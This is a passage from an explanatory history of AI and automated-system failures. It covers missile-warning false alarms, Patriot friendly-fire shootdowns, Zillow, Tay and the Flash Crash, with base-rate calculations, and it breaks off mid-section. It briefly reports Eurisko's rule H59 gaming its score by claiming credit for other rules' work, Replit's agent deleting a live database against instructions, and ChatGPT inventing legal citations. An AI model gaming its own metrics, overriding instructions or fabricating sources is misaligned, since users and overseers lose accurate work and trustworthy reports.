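# A chronology of documented AI system failures, from misidentified objects to disrupted financial markets

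## What counts as an AI failure, and a dated list

An AI failure occurs when an automated system that classifies, decides or acts does its intended task wrongly. The oldest well-documented cases come from the Cold War, when warning systems falsely reported missile attacks. Since then, trading programs, photo-tagging software, welfare calculations, test cars and chatbots have failed in public. More recently, so have AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Some of these failures killed people, while others lost a company some money or briefly embarrassed it.

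Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made one of the first attempts to list such cases by date. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen of them (the co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is a joke). The list starts in 1959 with the General Problem Solver, a program that worked on puzzles that people had translated into symbols, and ends with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Ten of the sixteen date from 2015 or 2016. The list later grew to several dozen entries, and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, called it a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures.

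The 2016 list followed three rules. Each entry had to be a failure of the intelligence that the system was meant to have, so a robot arm with a broken cable would not qualify. The list included only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, and it excluded failures caused by hacking or any other deliberate act. It therefore catalogues kinds of failure rather than counting failures, although the paper also claims to find an exponential trend in the dates.

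From the sixteen entries, Yampolskiy and his fictional colleague drew a generalisation: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." They concede that this may look trivial but use it to make predictions, such as that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. The generalisation is almost certainly true, but it also applies to other machines, such as lifts and kettles. Suppose a system fails once in a million uses, independently each time. The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which is about 63% at a million uses and keeps rising. Heavy enough use therefore makes at least one failure almost certain. The generalisation doesn't predict how often failures will happen or how much damage they will do.

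The paper admits that, on the loosest reading, any software with an "if" statement counts as a narrow form of AI, and every bug in it as an AI failure. An "if" statement is an instruction that runs only when some condition holds. Nearly every program has one, so this reading would make almost any software bug an AI failure.

### Where to draw the line

There is a case for a loose definition. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, deliberately cast a wide net, because people stop calling a technique "AI" once it becomes ordinary. A strict definition would keep dropping old cases for no better reason than that the technology had succeeded. But their own net brought in a design flaw in Intel chips, and a digital currency exchange that lost $137 million when the one person who held the master password died. Neither has anything to do with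 a machine's judgement. (Ontario's securities regulator later traced most of the exchange's losses to fraud by the man who had died.)

A more workable definition covers failures of systems that classify, decide or act automatically, where the software itself identified something or chose the next action without a person making that choice each time. This includes an order router that chooses how to send trades to the market. It narrowly excludes Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, because an operator entered and started every treatment. The definition is a convention and some cases are borderline, but it excludes most ordinary bugs without requiring a definition of intelligence.

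The failures counted here involve three kinds of system, which go wrong in different ways. A *learned model* gets its behaviour from training on data. When it labels a photograph wrongly, there is no faulty written instruction to correct, so engineers have to change the data or the training, or block the bad output. A *rule-based system* follows explicit instructions that people wrote to stand in for a judgement, such as a formula for deciding whether a welfare recipient owes money. The fault may be easy to see, and the formula may run exactly as written and still be wrong. *Plain software* also follows written instructions, but they only move, store or send things, without any built-in judgement. Many real products are mixtures. A self-driving car may recognise objects with a learned model and decide when to brake with hand-written rules.

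Scott and Yampolskiy also adopt the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's distinction between a failure, which is an event, and an error, which is a standing condition that may lead to a failure. A bad line of code is an error that can sit in a program for years before certain circumstances cause it to produce a failure.

An *AI incident* is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, whether or not the system failed. The largest public collection, the AI Incident Database, indexes harms and near harms, and its numbering had reached 1,697 by September 2026. That entry concerns a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing and her other partners. Nothing in the report suggests that the reader misread a plate, so this was an incident without a failure. Many failures harm nobody and so are not incidents.

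Once a case is in, there remains the question of how to describe it. Scott and Yampolskiy code each one along four dimensions:

- **Consequences**: physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and whether they fall on individuals, companies or communities.
- **Agency**: accidental (nobody could reasonably have foreseen it), negligent (somebody could have), intentional, or malicious.
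- **Preventability**: from trivially preventable to unpreventable.
- **Lifecycle stage**: the point at which the fault entered, from the original concept through design, development, testing and operation to decommissioning.

The lifecycle dimension is probably the most useful, because it allows for the possibility that the idea itself was bad and no amount of testing would have saved it. The codes for agency and preventability are more subjective, as Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge, and they report no check on whether two people would code the same case alike. They also use the word "failure" too broadly when they include Chinese software that censors mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre, since they say it does what its makers intended. By the definition used here, it is a harm, and possibly an incident, but not a failure.

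### False alarms, misses and base rates

Many of the systems in this history are meant to detect something, such as a missile, a gun, a wanted person or a fraudulent claim. A detector can report something that is not there, which is a *false alarm* (or false positive), or fail to report something that is, which is a *miss* (or false negative). Making a detector more sensitive usually leads to fewer misses but more false alarms, and which mistake is worse depends on what the detector is used for.

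The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how common the target is among everything the system examines. Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 bags, of which 100 contain a gun, and raises an alarm for 99% of the bags with guns and 1% of the bags without.

| | Bags | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a gun | 100 | 99 | 1 (miss) |
| Without a gun | 99,900 | 999 (false alarms) | 98,901 |
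| All | 100,000 | 1,098 | 98,902 |

The scanner is right about 99% of the bags, and yet only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, point to a gun. The general formula is

share of alarms that are genuine = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless cases that set it off. With *b* at 1 in 1,000, *f* would have to drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000 before even half the alarms were genuine. If guns became a hundred times rarer, there would be about a thousand false alarms for each real one.

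A maker can therefore truthfully advertise 99% accuracy even when guards find no gun in nine out of ten alarms. The guards may also learn to expect nothing, which is dangerous when someone does bring a gun. The base rate for nuclear attack has so far been zero, so every alarm of one has been false.

### Eurisko, Tay and Zillow Offers

Eurisko was a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford to discover new rules of thumb. Lenat supplied the first rules by hand, and the program then combined and altered them, giving each a "Worth" score based on how useful it proved. One of its successes came in 1981, when it designed the fleet that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%.

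One of the rules that Eurisko generated, H59, reached a Worth of 999, close to the maximum. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat describes examining it with some excitement and at first finding no reason for the score. He then discovered that whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. An ordinary safeguard would not have helped, because Eurisko's rules could rewrite any of its code, including the safeguard. Lenat eventually protected a small core of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another generated rule was meant to remove all machine-made rules on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko removed that rule early on by applying it to itself, which ended the problem.

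H59 harmed no one, but it is an early and clear case of a system raising its score without doing the work the score was supposed to measure.

Tay was a learned model, and it failed in front of a much larger audience. Microsoft put the chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to talk with users and learn from them. Within hours it was posting racist and abusive messages, some of which users had told it to repeat, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a weakness it had overlooked. By that account, Tay hardly belongs in a timeline that excludes deliberate causes. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the case as accidental, meaning that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. That seems generous for a program that learned from anonymous strangers on Twitter, and "negligent"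 would fit their definitions better.

It is unclear how much of the failure at Zillow, an American property website, was due to software. In 2018 the company launched Zillow Offers, which bought houses for cash, renovated them and resold them. An algorithm estimated prices, and human pricing analysts contributed to each offer. Zillow also had a newer valuation model, a neural network that estimated a house's value from its features, location and market trends.

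The business grew very fast in 2021. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It forecast further losses of $240 million to $265 million for the next quarter, closed Zillow Offers and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated.

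That explanation made Zillow a standard example of an algorithm losing a lot of money. Shareholders who sued the company gave a more complicated account, which the judge summarised in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. They alleged that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started an internal programme called Project Ketchup, under which managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%. According to the complaint, purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow also cut contractors' pay, many of them then took on less work, and unrenovated houses piled up.

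If the allegations are right, people raised offers above the model's valuations, so Zillow could have overpaid even if those valuations were perfectly accurate. The backlog would also have made forecasting harder, because houses that waited months for renovation required price predictions further ahead. The model may still have been partly at fault. In *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2025), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit quoted Zillow's own statement that the algorithm's error rate had been "far more volatile" than expected. A trial might have apportioned the blame, but there will probably not be one. *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026) reported in October that the company had agreed to pay without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval.

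### A dated list, 1959 to 2026

The list below is selective and biased towards cases that people investigated or argued over in public. "Mixed" means that the system combined learned models with hand-written rules.

| Year | System | Kind | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | General Problem Solver | Rule-based | Solved formal puzzles but not real-world problems | No harm; later researchers built in more specialised knowledge |
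| 1960 | US missile-warning radar, Greenland | Rule-based | Reported the rising Moon as a missile attack | An alert, which officers judged to be false |
| c. 1982 | Eurisko | Rule-based, able to rewrite its rules | One rule took credit for other rules' discoveries | Lenat put some code out of the program's reach |
| 1983 | Soviet early-warning satellites | Rule-based | Reported sunlight on clouds as missile launches | The duty officer judged the alarm false |
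| 2003 | Patriot air-defence batteries, Iraq war | Rule-based | Classified two friendly aircraft as missiles | Three airmen died |
| 2010 | Automated trading in US markets | Rule-based | One program sold heavily regardless of price, and others amplified the fall | The Dow Jones index fell about 9%, then regained most of the loss that afternoon |
| 2011 | Siri, Apple's voice assistant | Mixed | Treated "call me an ambulance" as a request for a nickname | No known harm |
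| 2012 | Knight Capital's order router | Plain software | Sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes | The firm lost about $460 million |
| 2013 | Image-recognition networks | Learned | Misclassified photographs after changes too small for people to notice | A laboratory finding, with no direct harm |
| 2015 | Google Photos | Learned | Labelled two Black people as gorillas | Google apologised and removed the label |
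| 2016 | Tay | Learned | Posted racist and abusive messages | Microsoft withdrew it within a day |
| 2016 | Tesla Autopilot | Mixed | Did not brake for a lorry crossing a Florida road | The driver died |
| 2016 | Robodebt, Australia | Rule-based | Averaged yearly income over fortnights and so calculated false debts | Hundreds of thousands of people faced unlawful demands |
| 2018 | Uber test car, Arizona | Mixed | Kept reclassifying a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road | The car struck and killed her |
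| 2020 | Facial recognition, Detroit police | Learned | Matched a shoplifter's image to the wrong man | Police held him for about 30 hours |
| 2021 | Zillow Offers | Learned, with human adjustments | Forecast resale prices badly | Write-downs, closure and a cut of a quarter of the staff |
| 2022 | Air Canada's website chatbot | Not disclosed | Told a passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after flying | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him |
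| 2023 | ChatGPT, in a New York lawsuit | Learned | Produced citations to cases that do not exist | The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty |
| 2024 | Google's AI search summaries | Learned | Recommended glue as a pizza ingredient | Google restricted the feature |
| 2025 | Replit's coding agent | Learned | Deleted a live database against instructions | The customer recovered the data and Replit apologised |
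| 2025 | Gun-detection cameras at a Maryland school | Learned | Flagged a crisp packet as a gun | Armed police handcuffed a student |
| 2026 | AI medical scribe, Australia | Learned | Reportedly added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record | Distress to the patient |

Several rows differ from older lists. The 1959 entry marks a limitation that became clear over years, not a specific failure in that year. The date of the Eurisko episode is approximate because neither Lenat's paper nor *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), the magazine-style profile that the 2016 timeline cites, gives one. The timeline's statement that Eurisko discovered how to cheat "instead" of making discoveries is also misleading, because the program did both.

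Under 2013, the timeline lists neural networks finding phantom objects in images of noise, but the paper it cites is about tiny alterations that make a network misclassify an ordinary photograph. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune published the work on noise images about a year later. The footnote to the 2010 crash leads to an article about software that predicts reoffending.

The table deliberately omits two of the timeline's entries. One is the industrial robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in 2015. Volkswagen's first findings pointed to human error, and a footnote in the same paper mentions an earlier death of this kind, that of Kenji Urada, whom a factory robot killed in Japan in 1981. The other is the claim that characters in a 2016 video game "designed unauthorized superweapons". The developer of the game, *Elite: Dangerous*, attributed the strange weapons to a networking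 fault that had merged the statistics of existing ones.

The car in the 2016 row was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, although the timeline lists it as self-driving. Tesla told drivers to keep watching the road. For the Uber death, Scott and Yampolskiy relied on a May 2018 press report that the software had dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm. Federal investigators later found that the software had tracked her for more than five seconds without reaching a stable classification.

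## Missile-warning and air-defence systems that misidentified objects, 1960 to 2003

A radar near Thule, in north-west Greenland, mistook the Moon for a missile attack. It belonged to the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of three stations that the United States built to watch the shortest route from the Soviet Union, over the Arctic. The Air Force had dropped the idea in 1955 because of its cost, then revived it within weeks of Sputnik's launch in October 1957. Planners expected a Soviet missile to take 33 to 46 minutes to reach the United States. They wanted at least 15 minutes' warning so that bombers could take off before missiles hit their bases.

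*History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study by Ray, describes how the station worked. Four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, swept the sky with two thin fans of radio pulses, one tilted 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees. A missile climbing towards the pole would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. From these crossings the computers got its position, course and speed, which they could use to calculate its path and predict its landing point to within 300 miles. The system was rule-based, and an object that crossed even one fan could register as a threat. Headquarters saw the overall threat as an alarm level, and the highest level at the time was five.

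The design also included a second kind of radar, a steerable dish that would track suspicious objects, reduce false alarms and help to predict impact areas. But the Defense Department had capped the budget, and Thule went into service at the start of October 1960 with only the radars that raised alarms. Construction of its tracking radar began that month, and tests ran until December 1961.

A few days later, on 5 October, the Moon rose in front of the antennas. It was more than eighty times as far away as the radar's estimated range, but the pulses were strong enough to reach it and the receivers sensitive enough to detect the echoes. The radar calculated distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo. An echo from the edge of the intended range would take about 0.03 seconds to return, while the Moon's took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, so a late echo of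 an old pulse could look like a quick echo of a recent one. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the BMEWS project manager Brainerd Holmes, the echoes looked on the screens exactly as missiles at much closer range might have. The 1957 specification required the system to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but apparently nobody had considered the Moon.

The alarm reached the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado Springs, at level five. But the computers predicted no impact points, and according to Ray, this is why NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a once-secret study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, adds that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also treated it as false. The Moon also moved far too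 slowly for a missile. By Ray's account, it took 20 minutes to get from the lower fan to the upper one. At a distance of 2,000 kilometres, the fans are only about 120 kilometres apart, which a long-range missile would climb in a minute or two. McManus (1996), a technician who worked at Thule, likewise writes in the memoir *BMEWS* that the angles and speeds did not fit those of a real threat.

Popular accounts are more dramatic. Time's *Actuals*, a review of a television dramatisation, describes more than a hundred objects on the screens and officers who were thinking of advising Washington to retaliate. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports nearly 1,000 missiles. McManus writes that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain headquarters were locked for several hours, but Ray places the operations centre in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base,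 and the underground headquarters was still years from completion. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, acknowledges that some accounts describe calm checking and others a sense of panic. The two official histories are better sources for the order of events, but they contain little about the mood in the room.

Wright also repeats the claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty. If it did, the figure could at most have described how well the echoes met the computer's criteria, because the probability of an attack also depends on the base rate of attacks.

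Engineers soon found a way to keep Moon echoes out of the computer. McManus calls the device a "Moon Gater" and says it shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half so that they ignored late echoes. Other false alarms followed. Test equipment and vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference that registered as threats. Satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans until a modification in July 1961. The designers had not allowed for any of these faults, and each needed a separate repair.

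### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union drew up plans for a combined network of radars and satellites in 1972. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the satellites carried infrared sensors, which could detect a missile's exhaust almost immediately after launch. Radars formed a second layer that would detect warheads later, as they approached Soviet territory. Because the two layers relied on different physics, something that fooled one would probably not fool the other.

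The satellites followed long elliptical orbits, from which they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc, so that a rising exhaust plume would stand out against dark space instead of sunlit ground. Computers at Serpukhov-15, a command centre near Moscow, searched the data for signs of a launch. This system was also rule-based. In outline, it classified any bright enough infrared source in the right place as a missile.

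Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning computers reported a missile launch from the United States, and later four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the reports false, and no missiles arrived. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds lined up with a satellite's view of the missile fields. To an infrared sensor, bright enough sunlight from those clouds can resemble a missile's exhaust plume. Soviet engineers later began comparing the data with those from a satellite in geostationary orbit, which stays above one point on the equator and sees the same clouds from a different angle.

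Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* summarises the reasons Petrov gave for disbelieving the alarm. The main one was that the system had reported too few missiles for an American first strike, which would have needed a barrage to cripple the Soviet Union. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

The first reason was a good one because five missiles could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's ability to strike back, so waiting would have carried relatively little military risk. The small number did not prove that the alarm was false, since five missiles could conceivably have been an accidental launch or an attack on a few command posts. The network's design reflected similar thinking. Podvig finds that its designers had to make it detect a massive attack, but not isolated launches.

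The absence of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. Petrov reached a conclusion after about five minutes, according to WGBH's *The Unsung Soviet Officer Who Averted Nuclear War* (2017). The radars could not detect objects below the horizon, and a missile from the American Midwest would still have been well below it at that point, so they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. The lack of detections became informative only later, when warheads should have come into view, and Petrov seems to have relaxed only after the time for impact had passed.

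#### What rests on Petrov's word

The story became public in the 1990s through the memoirs of General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and was the first to hear Petrov's report. He confirmed that the alarm had happened and that Petrov had acted correctly, so the outline of the story does not rest on Petrov's account alone.

Most of the rest, including what Petrov was thinking, how long he took and the mood in the room, comes from interviews he gave a decade or more after the event. He didn't always describe the decision in the same way. WGBH reports that he insisted to the end of his life that it owed more to gut feeling than to logic, and Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* quotes him on "a funny feeling in my gut". He could have had both a gut feeling and reasons, since an engineer who knows a system well may sense that something is wrong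 before working out why. But he may have assembled the tidy list of reasons partly afterwards.

Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. In some he kept the warning from his superiors and logged a malfunction, while in others he telephoned them to say the alarm was false. Votintsev's account fits the second version better. The difference matters less because the alerts went to the Soviet General Staff automatically, according to Russia Matters, a Harvard project on Russian affairs. Petrov's job was to say whether they were real. By his own account, he was praised at first, then reprimanded for not filling in the log. He thought a reward would have embarrassed the people responsible for the faulty system.

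#### How close it came to war

Specialists disagree about how close the false alarm came to causing a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, called it the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. The timing supports his view, because on 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, thought that a confirmed warning might have persuaded them to attack first.

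Podvig concludes in his history that early warning had a "rather limited" role in Soviet and Russian nuclear operations, because the network never covered every possible launch area and its commanders knew this. If he is right, the General Staff would probably have wanted radar confirmation of a false satellite report, and the radars would have detected no missiles. That would contradict the popular assumption that Soviet doctrine required immediate retaliation once the satellites reported a launch. But Podvig also writes that the time available for launching on warning is so short that the procedures have to be almost automatic, which leaves little chance to correct a mistake.

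The claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war goes beyond the evidence, because others would also have had to believe the alarm, and some of them would have had better information. But his was the first expert judgement they received, and if he had confidently confirmed the attack in a month as tense as September 1983, their decision would have been harder. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely war would then have been.

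### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines a radar, a control station and interceptor missiles. In the 2003 Iraq war, its main task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Its rule-based software sorted the objects on its radar by comparing their movements with programmed criteria.

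Just before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The aircraft was the second of a pair and had just begun to descend. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry, gives its height as 17,938 feet when the missile hit. Both crew members, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

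The Patriot radar had tracked a fast object descending towards the battery. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the software compared the object's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent with a profile of an anti-radiation missile. The profile was very broad because it was based on the many types available around the world. The board thought it should have been much narrower and should have reflected what Iraq actually had. A Tornado descending to land met the criteria, and the Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

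#### The failure of friend-or-foe identification

One more test, "identification friend or foe" (IFF), came between that symbol and a launch. Military aircraft carry an IFF transponder, which replies automatically when a radar sends it a coded signal. IFF can only identify friends, because a missing reply can mean an enemy, a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, or a friendly aircraft that uses codes the radar lacks. The Patriot software counted the lack of a reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile.

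The Tornado did not reply. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of identification code, encrypted (Mode 4) and unencrypted (Mode 1). The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The aircraft's transponder had passed a Mode 4 check on the ground before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the proper times. However, the board found no firm evidence that the transponder had responded to any identification signal during the mission. The most likely cause was a power supply failure, and some such failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A procedure existed for aircraft with broken transponders, but the crew could follow it only if they knew theirs was broken.

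The board counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. If the fault disabled only Mode 4, a Mode 1 interrogation might have saved the aircraft, but a complete loss of power would have disabled both modes.

#### One minute, and little else to go on

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they spoke to battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link to show them other units' view of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, using generic threats and paying little attention to false alarms. They fired, and the board found that they had complied with the rules of engagement. It also found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path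 was changing.

The air-route planners had also contributed. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for a return to base, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died while flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database lists the two shootdowns as incidents 444 and 445. According to the title of the second entry, White died after approval to fire. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot then bombed the radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile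 Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*.

#### What the Defense Science Board found

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. In the public summary of its classified report, the task force found that Mode 4 identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support to be fixed properly. It also found that air-defence units shared far less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".

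The task force also criticised how people used Patriot. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when there are many real targets and no time to study each one. But in Iraq, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The summary gives the ratio of friendly to enemy objects as 4,000 to 1, although its figures work out to about 4,600 to 1.

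These counts allow a rough version of the base-rate calculation, in which each flight is one opportunity for a mistake and each shootdown is one false alarm.

| | Total | Patriot fired | Patriot did not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy ballistic missiles | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 2 (false alarms) | 40,998 |
| All | 41,009 | 11 | 40,998 |

The base rate *b* was 9 in 41,009, or about 1 in 4,560. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, so *s*, the share of real cases caught, was 1. The false-alarm rate *f* was 2 in 41,000, or 1 in 20,500 flights. The share of targets that were genuine was then

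*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)) = 9 / (9 + 2), or about 82%.

By this measure, Patriot did not fire on 99.995% of friendly flights, but nearly one in five of the targets it fired at was a friendly aircraft. If it had fired on one friendly flight in a thousand, still 99.9% accuracy, it would have attacked 41 friendly aircraft, and only 18% of its targets would have been genuine. For 99% of its targets to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have had to be about 1 in 450,000 friendly flights.

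The calculation is crude. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and the task force estimated that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If there were two million, the two shootdowns amount to one fatal mistake per million observations. With only two shootdowns, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700. The figures also describe the software and its operators together. The public summary does not include the number of friendly aircraft that the software classified as missiles but the crews did not fire on, so the software's own false-alarm rate could have been much higher.

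The problem was probably worse for anti-radiation missiles. The nine genuine targets were all ballistic missiles, and the summary mentions no real attack by an anti-radiation missile. If there were none, every object the software classified as an anti-radiation missile was something else. Greater accuracy could have reduced the number of these mistakes, but it could not have made any such classification correct.

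The task force still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the attacking missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces. A system less ready to fire might have avoided hitting the aircraft but let a missile through.

After the inquiries, the commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command recommended that all aircrews test their IFF with a control authority after take-off. He also wanted a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's transponder could fail. The task force called for repairing Mode 4, creating protected return corridors for aircraft and giving Patriot operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

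### Why people caught the first two errors and missed the third

In all three years a person could have rejected the machine's classification, but under very different conditions. The 2003 column describes the Tornado, for which the public evidence is fuller.

| | Thule, 1960 | Soviet satellites, 1983 | Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Designed to give 15 minutes' warning | 5 to 10 minutes, by most accounts | About 1 minute |
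| Other evidence | No predicted impact points | Very few missiles; no radar contact | No IFF reply; no data link |
| Training and experience | A station in service for days | An engineer who distrusted a new system | A crew trained to trust the software |
| Next step if staff believed the alarm | Warn commanders | Warn commanders | Fire |

The Patriot crew probably needed more time, but time alone would not have been enough. They might have seen the track change if they had had another ten minutes, but after another ten seconds with the same display, they would still have had the same symbol, no transponder signal and the same training.

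At NORAD in 1960 and Serpukhov-15 in 1983, an alarm was not convincing without a second piece of evidence, so the missing impact predictions and the lack of radar detections were reasons to doubt the attack. Under the Patriot rules, the alarm stood unless a second piece of evidence, the IFF reply, cancelled it. IFF was meant to be an independent check, but a broken part in the aircraft produced the same silence as an enemy would, which strengthened the case for shooting at the aircraft.

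The danger also depended on what happened after someone believed a false alarm. A warning officer who believed one in 1960 or 1983 would have passed it to someone else, who could still have doubted it. Some military responses could also be reversed. Wainstein and colleagues point out that the United States could send its bombers into the air on an uncertain warning and call them back, which it could not do with missiles. A Patriot crew acting in self-defence needed no further decision to fire, and nobody could recall the interceptor.

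The Patriot crew also believed that the missile was coming for them. A single anti-radiation missile could have destroyed their radar and killed people near it, whereas Petrov could reason that his country would still be able to retaliate after a strike by five warheads. Unlike the inattentive safety driver in the Uber crash of 2018, the Patriot crew were watching their screen and responded as their instructors had taught them.

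The 1960 and 1983 incidents do not show that people are generally good at catching such errors. There was no attack on either occasion, so anyone inclined to disbelieve the warning would have been right, and it is unclear how the same people would have treated a real attack. The habit of disbelief that served Petrov well would have been dangerous for a Patriot crew facing one of the nine real missiles.

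This is also a reason to be careful with the task force's call for more operator control. The crew that shot down the Tornado already had the final decision on whether to fire, but they lacked information that could have shown them the software was wrong. A working data link or transponder would probably have helped them more than additional control.

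## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Within 36 minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then regained most of the loss. Traders soon called it the Flash Crash. At a hearing two weeks later, which the Senate Banking Committee published as *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), Senator Mark Warner put the temporary loss at $1 trillion. Unlike the radars at Thule and in Kuwait, which had mistaken one object for another, the trading programs mostly did what their owners had told them to do. The damage came from the way their orders affected one another.

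### Index futures and the people who trade them

The fall began in the market for index futures. A futures contract commits two parties to settle on a later date at a price they agree now. With an index future, the price is the level of a share index, and the parties settle in cash. The E-mini S&P 500, which trades only electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies, or about $55,000 on 6 May 2010. The seller of an E-mini gains $50 for each point the index then falls, so a fund that owns shares can sell E-minis to hedge, or offset its losses in a falling market.

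An *order book* lists unfilled offers to buy and sell, and the number of contracts in those offers is the market's depth. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so *market makers* buy from people who want to sell immediately and try to resell soon afterwards at a slightly higher price. They keep their holdings small in case the price moves against them. *High-frequency traders* also hold contracts only briefly, but they trade far more often and use faster computers.

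*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010, later revised) examines E-mini trades on the day of the crash and the three days before it, using records that identified the accounts on both sides of every trade. It classifies 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and 179 as market makers. In the three days before the crash, the high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of trading volume and the market makers for about 10%. Neither group had any duty to keep buying when prices fell.

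Other traders, called arbitrageurs, link the prices of futures and shares. SPY is an exchange-traded fund (ETF) that trades like a share and holds the shares in the S&P 500. When E-minis become cheap relative to SPY, arbitrageurs buy E-minis and sell SPY or the shares it holds. This keeps the prices in line, but it also spreads a fall in futures to the stock market within moments.

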